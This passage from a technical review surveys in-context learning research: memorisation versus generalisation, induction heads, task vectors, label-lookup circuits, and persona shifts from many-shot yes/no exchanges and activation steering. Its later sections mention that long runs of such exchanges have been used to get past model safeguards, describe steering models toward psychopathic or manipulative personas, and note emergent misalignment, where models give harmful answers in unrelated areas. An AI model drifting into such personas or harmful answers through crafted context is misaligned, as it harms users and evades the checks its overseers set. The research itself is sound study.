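The networks seem to learn the general strategy first and the memorising one later, although the memorising one fits the training data better. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between error and complexity. They found the same two kinds of behaviour in three other tasks: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression and classification. In each, they treated training as a Bayesian choice between a memorising predictor $M$, which assumes that every sequence comes from one of the $D$ training tasks, and a generalising predictor $G$, which assumes the wider distribution from which those tasks came. After $N$ training steps, the log-odds between them are

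$$\ln\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\ln 2\,\big(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G(D)^{\beta}\big).$$

$\Delta L$ is how much memorising lowers the average error on the training data. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated this complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs, and fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the behaviour of the networks.

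Early in training the first term is small, so the simpler generalising predictor dominates. The term then grows with $N$ and may eventually outweigh the difference in complexity, at which point the memorising predictor dominates. More tasks delay this switch, because the memorising predictor has to store them all and so becomes more complex. The delay grows faster than the complexity term. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling that term would quadruple the number of steps needed. If there are so many tasks that memorising them barely lowers the error, the switch may never happen.

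The formula's predictions explained 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' outputs in linear regression, and the fit was similarly close in the other two tasks. However, only two predictors were serious candidates in these tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues compared the formula with the networks only on sequences from the training tasks. In the urn task, the last two switches they observed came later than predicted. The formula also describes only which predictor the outputs resemble, not how the network produces them.

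### Separate circuits for recall and estimation

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for those mechanisms in two-layer networks like Park's. They replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered formed a different circuit for each of the four strategies.

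The circuit that estimates from pairs is an induction head, which works in two steps. In the first layer, attention copies the preceding symbol into each position. In the second layer, the head looks for positions where the preceding symbol matches the current one, and averages the symbols at those positions. In ABABAB, the current symbol is the final B. The third and fifth symbols also follow a B, and both are A, so the head predicts A.

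The circuit that recalls stored chains from pairs also begins by combining each symbol with its predecessor. Its second attention layer then averages over all the pairs in the context, instead of looking for matches, and produces a single vector that Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. The last feed-forward network combines this vector with the current symbol and predicts from the stored table for the corresponding chain. When Gibson and colleagues patched the task vector from one chain's sequence into a run on another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the first chain, although the context still came from the second.

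The task vector is a compact state of the kind that the second reading of "internal algorithm" requires, since one vector sets the prediction for every current symbol. But it only identifies a chain from training. Gibson and colleagues found that it encodes how probable each stored chain is, and does not directly encode the pair frequencies in the context. To learn a new chain, these networks rely on the induction head, a general lookup procedure that gathers the relevant pairs again for each symbol and so needs no summary of the whole chain. This may not be true of every transformer, since in a simplified model a circuit built around a task vector could also generalise to new chains under some conditions.

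How well each circuit would eventually predict does not fully determine which one a network uses. With fewer than about 94 training chains, the recall circuit formed first and the induction head never appeared. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to competition during training, in which the circuit that predicts better early on gains influence over the output and also receives more of the training signal. To test this, they slowed the learning of the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain during training, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. Among networks trained on 94 chains that differed only in their random seeds, some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, so the training data is not always enough to predict the strategy.

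They also estimate a second threshold, at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, the network learns to estimate new chains but eventually reverts to recall. Above the second, it apparently never reverts, because it cannot store so many chains. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because near the threshold the wait before recall returns becomes too long to observe. The wait roughly quadruples each time the distance to the threshold halves.

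Recall has an advantage in short contexts because identifying a stored chain takes fewer symbols than estimating a new one. Park and colleagues found that changing the context length alone could change which strategy dominated. The length of the training sequences separately affects how soon the induction head forms. In a simplified network, Gibson and colleagues found that the number of training steps needed for it to form grows in proportion to $n/\ln n$, where $n$ is the sequence length. Going from 256 to 1,024 symbols would then take about 3.2 times as many steps.

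### Hidden Markov models in large language models

Nobody can calculate such a threshold for a large language model, but researchers can give the model sequences from newly invented random sources. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with hidden Markov models in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*. In a hidden Markov model, an observer can't see the chain's states, only symbols whose probabilities depend on the current state. For example, a machine might switch between a good and a faulty mode while an observer sees only the parts it produces. The last part alone is an unreliable guide to the mode, so a good prediction should also take account of earlier parts.

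Dai and colleagues tested open-weight Qwen and Llama models on 234 hidden Markov models with up to 64 hidden states and 64 symbols. They gave the language models between 4 and 2,048 observations and no further training. Their benchmark was the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely series of hidden states, and they supplied it with the true probabilities. The language models' accuracy generally rose with more observations, and it reached the benchmark on hidden Markov models that were fairly predictable and whose past quickly became irrelevant. On those that were more random or had longer memories, the language models fell short of the benchmark or needed much longer contexts to reach it, and the benchmark also did worse.

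In one typical case, with eight hidden states and eight symbols, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights also outperformed several standard methods that learned from the same observations. One was Baum–Welch, the usual procedure for fitting hidden Markov models, which did worse even though Dai and colleagues gave it the number of hidden states.

The models could hardly have recalled these particular random sources from training, so they must have estimated something from the context, though not necessarily the hidden states. When earlier symbols quickly become irrelevant, a predictor given the true probabilities but only the latest symbol does almost as well as the benchmark. High accuracy on such sources is therefore weak evidence that a model has reconstructed the hidden process.

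In a follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, the same group (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) investigated what the models compute. They tested 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on 75 hidden Markov models, using contexts of up to 4,096 observations. No known algorithm matched the language models in every case. The closest were two families of methods that predict from a short window of recent symbols, and a "spectral" method that predicts from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples.

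Dai and colleagues then searched the activations for signals that these algorithms would produce. They found compact signals that influenced the predictions when altered, and the models used different signals for different kinds of source. Some information was already readable in earlier layers, but later computation didn't use it. The large models, like Park's small networks, thus have several strategies, though this doesn't show that the same competition produced them.

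### A stricter test of learning

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, reached a less favourable conclusion from a very different set of tasks. He tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine problems with exact answers, and made 1.89 million test predictions with each. The models had to decide, for example, whether a string contained an even number of zeros, whether one half of a string was the reverse of the other, or whether a path visited every point of a graph exactly once. The prompts contained between 0 and 100 examples. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, so his accuracies are a poor guide to current systems.

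Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful that people often associate with in-context learning. With many examples, the models did almost as well when random words replaced the instructions, and the order of the examples made little difference. This counts against the idea that the instructions merely reminded the models of a familiar task. But average accuracy differed by up to 31 per cent between closely related tasks, and simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on half the tasks. Accuracy also fell as test items became less like the examples, especially when the prompt told the model to reason step by step or when the model had optimised its own instructions.

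De Wynter accepts that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but does not consider it robust. His criterion is a stricter version of "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard definition in computer science. The standard definition draws the examples and test items from the same distribution, while his requires a learner to keep its error low, with high probability, even when the test items come from a different one. The regression network of Garg and colleagues could meet the standard definition and fail his, because it did poorly on inputs much larger than those in training. Dai and colleagues did not test this. They used sources that were new to the models, but the symbol to be predicted always came from the same source as the context.

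The tasks also require different abilities. In many of the hidden Markov models, recent symbols carry most of the useful information, so a language model can predict well from their statistics. In the zero-counting task, changing a single digit reverses the correct answer, and no short part of the string gives a clue to it. De Wynter argues that language models rely on statistical features of the prompt and miss the relations within the data. A language model that worked this way would do well on many hidden Markov models and struggle with tasks like counting zeros, so the two sets of results are compatible.

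Finally, the highest possible accuracy differs between the studies. Chance limits how well anyone can predict the output of a hidden Markov model, so a language model can match the benchmark and still often be wrong. De Wynter's problems have exact answers, so any accuracy below 100 per cent is a failure to apply the rule.

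## How a model learns two invented labels from a dozen examples

Labelling ordinary sentences with invented words is simpler than predicting the output of a hidden Markov model, and researchers have traced in some detail how pretrained language models do it. A prompt might list twelve short sentences, with "foo" after the six that describe something pleasant and "bar" after the six complaints, and end with a new, unlabelled sentence. The right label depends entirely on how the examples pair sentences with labels.

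### Random, invented and reversed labels

In 2022 it was unclear whether language models used the pairing of inputs with labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six models sixteen examples of a task, but drew each label at random from the possible answers. They used 26 datasets, though they tested the two largest models on only six. The random labels lowered most models' scores by no more than five percentage points. Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences mostly lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the usual labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The examples seemed to work mainly by indicating the kind of text and the possible answers, which is task recognition.

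Three of the models had little accuracy to lose, because they did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets when they predicted labels directly. One of them, GPT-J, still lost nearly ten points on classification when every label was wrong. The usual labels also had familiar meanings, so the experiment shows that models can often manage without correct pairings of inputs and labels, but it doesn't show that they can't learn a pairing.

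Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested this by changing the labels in two ways. When they replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much of their accuracy and large ones lost little. They also swapped the usual labels, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. Measured against the true labels, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, then fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7 per cent, so the model followed the examples most of the time. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

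Instruction tuning, a form of further training, made Google's PaLM models better at learning meaningless labels but worse at overriding meaningful ones. The instruction-tuned versions did better than the originals with "foo" and "bar". With reversed labels, the originals scored as low as 31 per cent, but the instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, although none of that training used reversed labels.

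*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an "override rate" of exactly zero as evidence that small models never learn a reversed mapping, but the rate would be zero for any model because it counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which is impossible with two labels. The share of answers that matched the reversed labels is more informative. It was about 52 per cent on two sets of film reviews, roughly what chance would give. As in GPT-3, the reversed examples had cancelled the usual meaning of the labels without replacing it.

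### Heads that copy and vectors that carry a task

These experiments changed the prompt and recorded the answers, while other researchers looked for the components responsible. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that most in-context learning, even in large models, comes from induction heads. Gibson and colleagues later found the same kind of circuit in their networks trained on Markov chains. In ordinary text, an induction head favours "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" because "sat" followed "cat" earlier.

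Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form early in training, when the model suddenly gets much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, they acknowledged that their evidence was mainly correlational. They measured in-context learning in its broadest sense, as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. A head that copies repeated phrases could improve that measure without learning any task.

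Literal copying can't label a new sentence, because that sentence hasn't appeared earlier in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggested that some attention heads match passages that are similar but not identical. They did not show how this would work for a labelling task in a large model.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that pretrained language models form a vector for each task. Their prompts contained examples such as "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", followed by an unrelated input and an arrow. They took the vector at that last arrow from a middle layer and inserted it into a run that contained only a new input and an arrow. With the vector, the model kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy it had with the examples. Without the vector or the examples, it got only 10 to 20 per cent of the answers right. The vector could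 also outweigh examples of another task. When the examples called for the last item of a list and the vector came from the first-item task, the model gave the first item 78 per cent of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced similar vectors to a few attention heads, which attend mostly to the example outputs. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of ten of the 448 heads and inserted the result into prompts with no examples. Accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, counting only inputs the model answered correctly when given ten examples. The vector for antonyms also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences.

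According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), the heads that supply function vectors are largely distinct from induction heads and contribute more to in-context learning. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes a two-step process in Gemma-2 2B, in which lower layers represent each example in the context of the previous ones and higher layers combine these representations to identify the task. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, found that a circuit for applying abstract rules is already active when the model has too few examples to be accurate. The contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold as the number of examples increased from one to ten.

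Hendel and Todd mostly used tasks the models already knew, such as naming capitals, translating words and finding antonyms. A single vector can select such a task because the weights contain the answers. The meanings of "foo" and "bar" aren't in the weights, so the network also has to carry over from the examples which label goes with which kind of input.

### From the first label to the answer

In the preprint *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three base models do this: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with three to four billion weights. Their account is most detailed for Qwen, which has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each. Each line of their prompts has a sentence, an arrow and a label, except the last, which ends at the arrow. The model then predicts the next token. Suppose the last sentence is "I would not go back to that place", so the right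 answer is "bar".

In the middle layers, about twenty heads, which Gao and Gao call writer heads, attend from each label back to the sentence before it and add the sentence's class to the residual stream at the label. The vector at the first "bar" then encodes both that the label is "bar" and that it follows a complaint. Later heads can match the class as a key and copy the label as a value.

At the last arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 add information about the class of the new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers, called the readers, compare this information with the keys at the labels. The six labels that follow complaints match best, so the readers mostly copy "bar" to the last arrow. Later components convert the copied information into a higher score for "bar".

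Two other groups of heads regulate the lookup. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect when a label has occurred before, and their signal helps activate the lookup. Another 24 heads in the upper layers, called the brakes, lower the score of whichever label came last.

A reader head is in effect an induction head that matches classes instead of tokens. Olsson and colleagues had suggested this kind of loose matching, but their account lacked the earlier step in which other heads store the class at the label.

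### Changing a label or a sentence

To test this account, Gao and Gao compared prompts that were identical except in one place. They measured the margin, their term for the log-odds of the correct label against the other one. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other.

In one experiment they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which reverses the right answer. In another they kept the labels but replaced one example's sentence with one from the other class, so that "foo" followed a complaint. They then patched only the keys, or only the values, that eight of the readers took from the labels. The table shows how much each change moved Qwen's margin, in nats.

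| Change to the prompt | Whole change | Keys of eight readers | Values of eight readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced, other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| One sentence replaced, same class | +0.08 | within 0.06 of zero | within 0.06 of zero |

The labels affect the answer through the values, and the sentences affect it through the keys. Replacing a sentence with one from the other class also changes its words, so the last row is a control in which the words change but the class stays the same. In that row, the answer hardly changed. An example therefore affects the answer through the class of its sentence and the label that follows it.

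The eight readers account for only part of either effect. All the values at the labels in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86 per cent of the exchange's effect. For the changed sentence, a patch at the labels in the same layers accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. Gao and Gao say in the text that this patch covers only keys, but their table of effects lists keys and values together, so the results from the eight readers are clearer evidence that the class is in the key. In Llama, the same change of sentence moved the margin by only 0.23 nats. Most of that came from the middle layers, which fits the proposed order of steps, because the early layers have not yet stored the class and the late layers come after the readers have used it.

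Patching the keys and values at the labels in every layer reproduced the label exchange exactly, but Gao and Gao prove that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, so the result is weaker than it looks. The labels are the only tokens that differ between the two prompts. If every layer receives the labels' keys and values from the other prompt, the remaining positions compute what they would have computed in that prompt.

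### Opening the lookup

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a reader has to attend somewhere even when there is nothing to copy. In these models it mostly attends to the first token of the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. Suppose that $n$ of $N$ labels match the new sentence, each with match score $L$, and that the other labels have a score of zero. If the first token has score $S$ and all remaining positions together have weight $r$ before normalisation, the share of attention that goes to the matching labels is

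$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+r+e^{S}} .$$

Suppose two of four examples match, with $e^L=4$ and $r=0$. If $e^S$ is 100, the matching labels get $8/110$, or about 7 per cent, of the attention, and the reader copies almost nothing from them. If $S$ falls by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, $e^S$ falls to 10 and the matching labels get $8/20$, or 40 per cent. Their share rises because less attention goes to the first token, although the match itself is no better.

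Gao and Gao found a single direction in the residual stream at the last arrow that has roughly this effect. It distinguishes prompts in which some label has repeated from prompts in which every label is different. When they added it to prompts without repeats, the score of the first token fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels in three strong readers. Random directions of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats. This signal, which they call the gate, would explain why one example per class was so much less useful than two. The model gave the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six.

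The gate is the least complete part of the account. Removing the sixteen heads that detect repeats moved Qwen's gate signal only about halfway to its value in prompts without repeats, and Gao and Gao don't know where the rest comes from. In their account, the gate affects the answer through the readers' queries, but only a quarter to a third of the effect passed through the queries of twenty readers they tested. In SmolLM3 and Llama, removing the detectors moved the gate signal in the expected direction but did not affect the answers as predicted. Llama also gives a label in 67 per cent of prompts where no label has repeated, compared with 10 per cent for Qwen.

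Training may produce a gate when looking up a label helps in only some prompts. Gao and Gao trained small transformers, with 3.4 million weights, on an artificial labelling task. When the examples always determined the last label, the networks developed keys, values and readers but no gate. In another version, the last label was unpredictable whenever no label had repeated, so looking it up was useless in those prompts. Four of five networks learned this version, and all four developed a gate. Most ordinary text contains no list of labelled examples, so a pretrained model that always copied a label after an arrow would often be wrong.

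### Ninety readers and two dozen brakes

Gao and Gao also removed groups of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts. They chose the heads on one set of prompts, tested them on another, and compared them with random heads from the same layers. Removing twenty readers lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats (95 per cent interval 0.55 to 0.95), while removing twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. The most important single reader accounted for only 0.09 nats.

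They then replaced the output of those twenty readers with their output from a prompt in which one example had changed class. In Qwen, this reproduced 1.08 of the 1.80 nats by which the two prompts differed, or 60 per cent. With another pair of labels the share was 57 per cent. In Llama it was about half. In SmolLM3 it was slightly more than the whole difference, so other components must have offset part of the readers' effect. The readers are therefore the main route from the examples to the answer, but in Qwen and Llama much of the effect takes some other route.

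According to Gao and Gao, the models need so many readers because each one has too little influence on the output. No head in Qwen contributes more than 0.2 nats directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats takes at least seven. Two tests of this explanation fell short of its predictions. Removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last layers should have lowered the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but it lowered it by 0.16, and the interval included zero. If only strength mattered, a few amplified readers should also be able to replace the rest. Removing seventeen of the twenty lowered the margin by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three restored only about half of that. The other readers apparently supply information that these three lack.

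The formula for attention also failed on prompts longer than those used to fit it. Values fitted on prompts with twelve examples predicted each head's attention fairly well with only one example per class, but with eighteen examples they mostly predicted too much attention to the matching labels. One reader gave 18 per cent of its attention to six matching labels and 19 per cent to nine. The extra examples shared an almost fixed amount of attention, which may limit how much a longer list can help.

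Removing the 24 brakes nearly tripled the average margin, but it also biased the model towards whichever label came last, because the readers give more weight to later examples. The brakes make the model somewhat less confident, but they also make its answer depend less on the order of the list. Gao and Gao expected training on longer lists to strengthen the brakes, because a bias towards the last label does more damage in those lists. After 400 steps of such training, the brakes were no stronger than after the same training on short lists.

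Finally, they tested whether the heads they had identified were enough on their own. At the last arrow, they kept 79 heads and the late feed-forward networks, and replaced the output of every other head with its output from a similar prompt. About 60 per cent of the margin remained. When they kept 189 heads, or 16 per cent of the total, the margin was higher than in the intact model, because many of the replaced heads had been reducing it. The result depends heavily on what replaces the original outputs. When Gao and Gao used averages from ordinary text in an earlier version of the test, their heads did no better than random ones. All positions before the last arrow ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

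### Familiar words as labels

The same method helps explain the older results with meaningful labels. Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals, food and other topics either with the matching word or with the two words swapped. The margin is always measured for the label that the examples call for. Half the sum of the two margins is the part that comes from the examples, and half the difference is the part that comes from the meaning of the words. They measured both parts in four Qwen3 base models.

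| Weights | Matching labels | Exchanged labels | Part from examples | Part from word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

When the labels are exchanged, the effects of the examples and the meaning of the words cancel in the smallest model, so its answers are no better than chance. In the largest, the examples outweigh the meaning by 1.05 nats, or odds of nearly three to one. This agrees with the finding by Wei and colleagues that larger models follow reversed labels. However, readers, brakes and a working gate are all present at 0.6 billion weights, and the balance between the examples and the meaning of the words changes with size. Wei and colleagues instead took following reversed labels to be an ability that appears only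 in large models.

Gao and Gao attribute much of this change to brakes, the heads that suppress the meaning of the words. The combined effect of the brakes grows with model size, from 1.7 to 4.0 nats, but that of the readers also grows, from 2.1 to 5.9 nats. Results from four models in one family aren't enough to tell which of the two is responsible.

The table also suggests why random labels lowered accuracy so little in the experiments of Min and colleagues. In the model with 4 billion weights, word meaning alone favors the correct label by about 2.5 nats. If random labels removed only the examples' contribution, the correct label would still be about twelve times as likely as the other. Accuracy would barely fall, even though the model uses the pairing of inputs and labels when it is consistent. Gao and Gao did not run this experiment, so this explanation is only an inference from their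 numbers.

In a partial check on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, an assistant model, both parts of the margin were about two and a half times as large as in the base model, and their ratio was almost the same. The 189 heads identified in the base model, used alone, preserved 79 per cent of the part of the margin that came from the examples. Instruction tuning apparently strengthened the existing procedure without replacing it. The test used the same short lists of labelled sentences, not conversations.

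### A procedure from training, entries from the prompt

This is good evidence for the first reading of "internal algorithm". The same kinds of heads do the same jobs for different sentences, classes and labels, and their connections are in the weights. The prompt supplies the entries, here that "foo" follows pleasant sentences and "bar" follows complaints. Gao and Gao found no step that resembled gradient descent.

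The model learns from the examples which label goes with which class, but it must already be able to recognise the classes. Qwen could learn labels for sentiment, topic or language, all of which it already represents internally. It did not learn labels that depended on the third letter of a word or on a rule about digits, however many examples it had, and a simple linear method could not read these classes from its activations. On one such task, Gao and Gao inserted the missing class into the activations by hand, at the labels and at the last arrow, and accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

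Evidence for the second reading is weaker. The network stores a separate entry at every label and reads the entries again for each new sentence, so a compact rule such as "complaints are bar" does not seem necessary. Gao and Gao compare the information that two heads write at the last arrow to a task vector. But that information is the class of the current sentence, so it changes with the sentence, whereas Hendel and colleagues took their vectors from an irrelevant input and found that they worked for many others. Gao and Gao do not report the corresponding test for invented labels, which would check whether a vector taken from a prompt with examples can label new sentences in a run without them.

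Their detailed account covers prompts with two classes, mostly single-token labels, and up to twelve short examples. The largest model they examined had 8 billion weights, far fewer than GPT-3. They wrote every label in the prompt themselves. In a conversation, some earlier labels might be the assistant's own answers, which could be wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether the same heads would store and read those labels in the same way.

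## Yes-or-no exchanges that shift a model's persona

The labelling experiments put the examples and their labels in one block of text. Spreading them over user and assistant turns is closer to a conversation, because the pattern is then in the answers the assistant appears to have given. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave models histories of up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answers questions about character as a certain kind of person would. They then measured how likely the next answer was to fit the same character, or persona.

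### A character made of short answers

Each exchange asks whether the assistant would make a certain statement, and the assistant replies only "Yes" or "No". In a history for the moral-nihilist persona, for example, the assistant might answer "Yes" to the statement that no act is really right or wrong, and "No" to the statement that cruelty is wrong even if nobody finds out. The other four main personas were psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and the belief that life has no meaning.

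Each persona had 1,000 statements. The in-character answer was "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the other half, so a model that only repeated the most common earlier answer would be in character about half the time. To do better, it would have to connect the answers to what the statements mean.

Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the experiments with Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each length of history, they drew 100 random sequences of exchanges, added a random final question to each and averaged the probability of the answer that fit the persona. That probability was low without a history. It rose slowly over the first exchanges, then quickly, and levelled off near its maximum within 128 exchanges. The larger Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few exchanges. Predicting when the shift will happen has practical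 value because other researchers have used long runs of such exchanges to get past models' safeguards.

The user turns contain only the questions, which would be the same whatever the assistant answered. All the evidence about character is in the assistant turns, which Bigelow and colleagues wrote themselves. The experiment therefore tests how replies written in the assistant's role affect a later answer, not the effect of a user's corrections or of answers the model generated itself.

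### Evidence that adds up

Bigelow and colleagues describe the model as if it were weighing two possibilities: that it is playing the persona, $c$, or that it is not, $c'$. They call the probability of $c$ the model's belief. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after some evidence equal the log-odds at the start plus the weight of the evidence. Their formula is

$$\ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},\qquad p(c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+am+\gamma N^{1-\alpha})}},$$

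where both probabilities take account of the history. They treat $p(c)$ as the probability that the next answer is in character. The starting belief is $b$, and $N$ is the number of exchanges. If $\alpha$ were zero, every exchange would add the same amount, $\gamma$. With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, each exchange adds less than the one before.

The power $N^{1-\alpha}$ comes from earlier measurements, in which a model's prediction error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples. If the $n$th exchange contributes about $A/n^{\alpha}$, then $N$ exchanges contribute about $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma = \frac{A}{1-\alpha}$. The formula for the choice between memorising and generalising predictors contains the same power, but there $N$ is the number of training steps.

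The remaining term, $am$, describes activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs. To find the direction for a persona, Bigelow and colleagues gave the model one question at a time, each with an answer that either fitted the persona or did not. They averaged the activations at the last token for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other. They then added $m$ times the result to the residual stream at one layer, the twelfth in Llama-3.1-8B. A negative $m$ steers the model away from the persona. The constant $a$ converts the steering strength $m$ into log-odds.

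An invented example shows how the terms combine. Let $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so the log-odds without steering are $-6+\sqrt N$. The last column adds steering with $am=2$.

| Exchanges | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
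| 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The probability reaches one half when the log-odds are zero, which happens at

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

This gives a midpoint of $6^2=36$ exchanges without steering and $4^2=16$ with it. Equally strong steering in the opposite direction would raise the midpoint to $8^2=64$.

The formula contains no threshold at which a new process starts, although Bigelow and colleagues call such shifts sudden. The first exchange raises the log-odds by 1 nat and the thirty-seventh by only 0.08. Yet the first raises the probability by less than half a percentage point and the thirty-seventh by about two points, because a given step in log-odds changes a probability most when the probability is near one half. Someone who saw only the answers would notice almost no change over the first few exchanges, even though each of them adds more evidence than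 any later exchange.

### What a close fit proves

For each persona and model, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 history lengths. They then tested the formula on data left out of the fit. Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma. They also used the formula to predict how many exchanges it takes for the probability to reach one half, with correlations of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 for the models in the same order.

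These figures are impressive for so short a formula, but the test was fairly easy. Each time, the omitted data came from two or three neighbouring steering strengths, and the fit included similar strengths at every history length. The result shows that the formula can fill gaps in a set of measurements, but not that it can predict the midpoint for a new persona or the course of a conversation longer than those measured. The averages also include long stretches near the maximum, where any curve that levels off will fit well. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model was already more likely to show, such as an interest in music or science.

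The fit also does not show which computation the model performs. The formula is a logistic regression, a standard way of fitting S-shaped curves, and Bigelow and colleagues do not compare it with other such curves. Any process that adds a shrinking amount to the log-odds with each example would produce much the same shape. One candidate is the lookup that Gao and Gao traced for invented labels. The two classes would be accepted and rejected statements, the labels would be "Yes" and "No", and the lookup would not need to store anything about a character.

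One of Bigelow and colleagues' tests makes this alternative more plausible. They gave Llama sentences from financial news and rotated the labels "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" so that each had the wrong meaning. The model needed many more examples than for the personas, but the same formula predicted its answers with a correlation of 0.96. Rotated labels have no personality, so a good fit cannot be evidence that the model has taken one on.

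Averaging can also hide differences between individual histories. If the mean probability after 36 exchanges is 0.5, every history might give 0.5, or half might give 0.99 and half 0.01. Only the first case would fit a belief that grows smoothly within a conversation. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than the raw data, and compare this with findings that groups of people can behave optimally when individuals don't.

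The steering results are stronger evidence about the mechanism than the curves, because they come from an intervention inside the network. Steering along a single direction shifted the log-odds in proportion to the steering strength, at many history lengths, so some compact quantity in the activations influences these answers. The second reading of "internal algorithm" also requires the conversation to set that quantity. The results do not show this, because Bigelow and colleagues made their steering vectors from single questions without a history. When they recomputed the vector with even one exchange before the question, its direction changed abruptly. The new vector had a weaker effect than the old one when rescaled to the same length, which they cannot yet explain. They did not test whether copying a vector from a long history into an empty chat would reproduce the persona.

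They interpret steering as a change in the model's starting belief, and the exchanges as evidence. The sum would be the same if steering counted as a fixed amount of evidence, so the data don't favor their interpretation over this one.

Beyond a certain strength, which varied between personas, steering also became less effective, and the answers drifted towards an even split even after long histories. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect at any strength. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the belief nonlinearly, that they may not represent the concept at all, or that the method of building the vectors may have failed. They tried only one method and considered only choices between two possibilities. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), a group with several of the same members, write that there is no mechanistic account of how models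 encode and update such beliefs. They found that Llama-3.2's representations of the mean and spread of a series of numbers lay on curved surfaces, which a single straight direction would describe only locally.

### Harmful advice and unrelated questions

In the persona experiments, the last question always had the same form as the earlier ones. If a model has really taken on a character, its answers to unrelated questions should change too. Researchers first saw this happen after fine-tuning, when models trained on insecure code or bad advice in one field began to give harmful answers in others. They call this emergent misalignment, and a few examples in the context can also produce it in at least some models.

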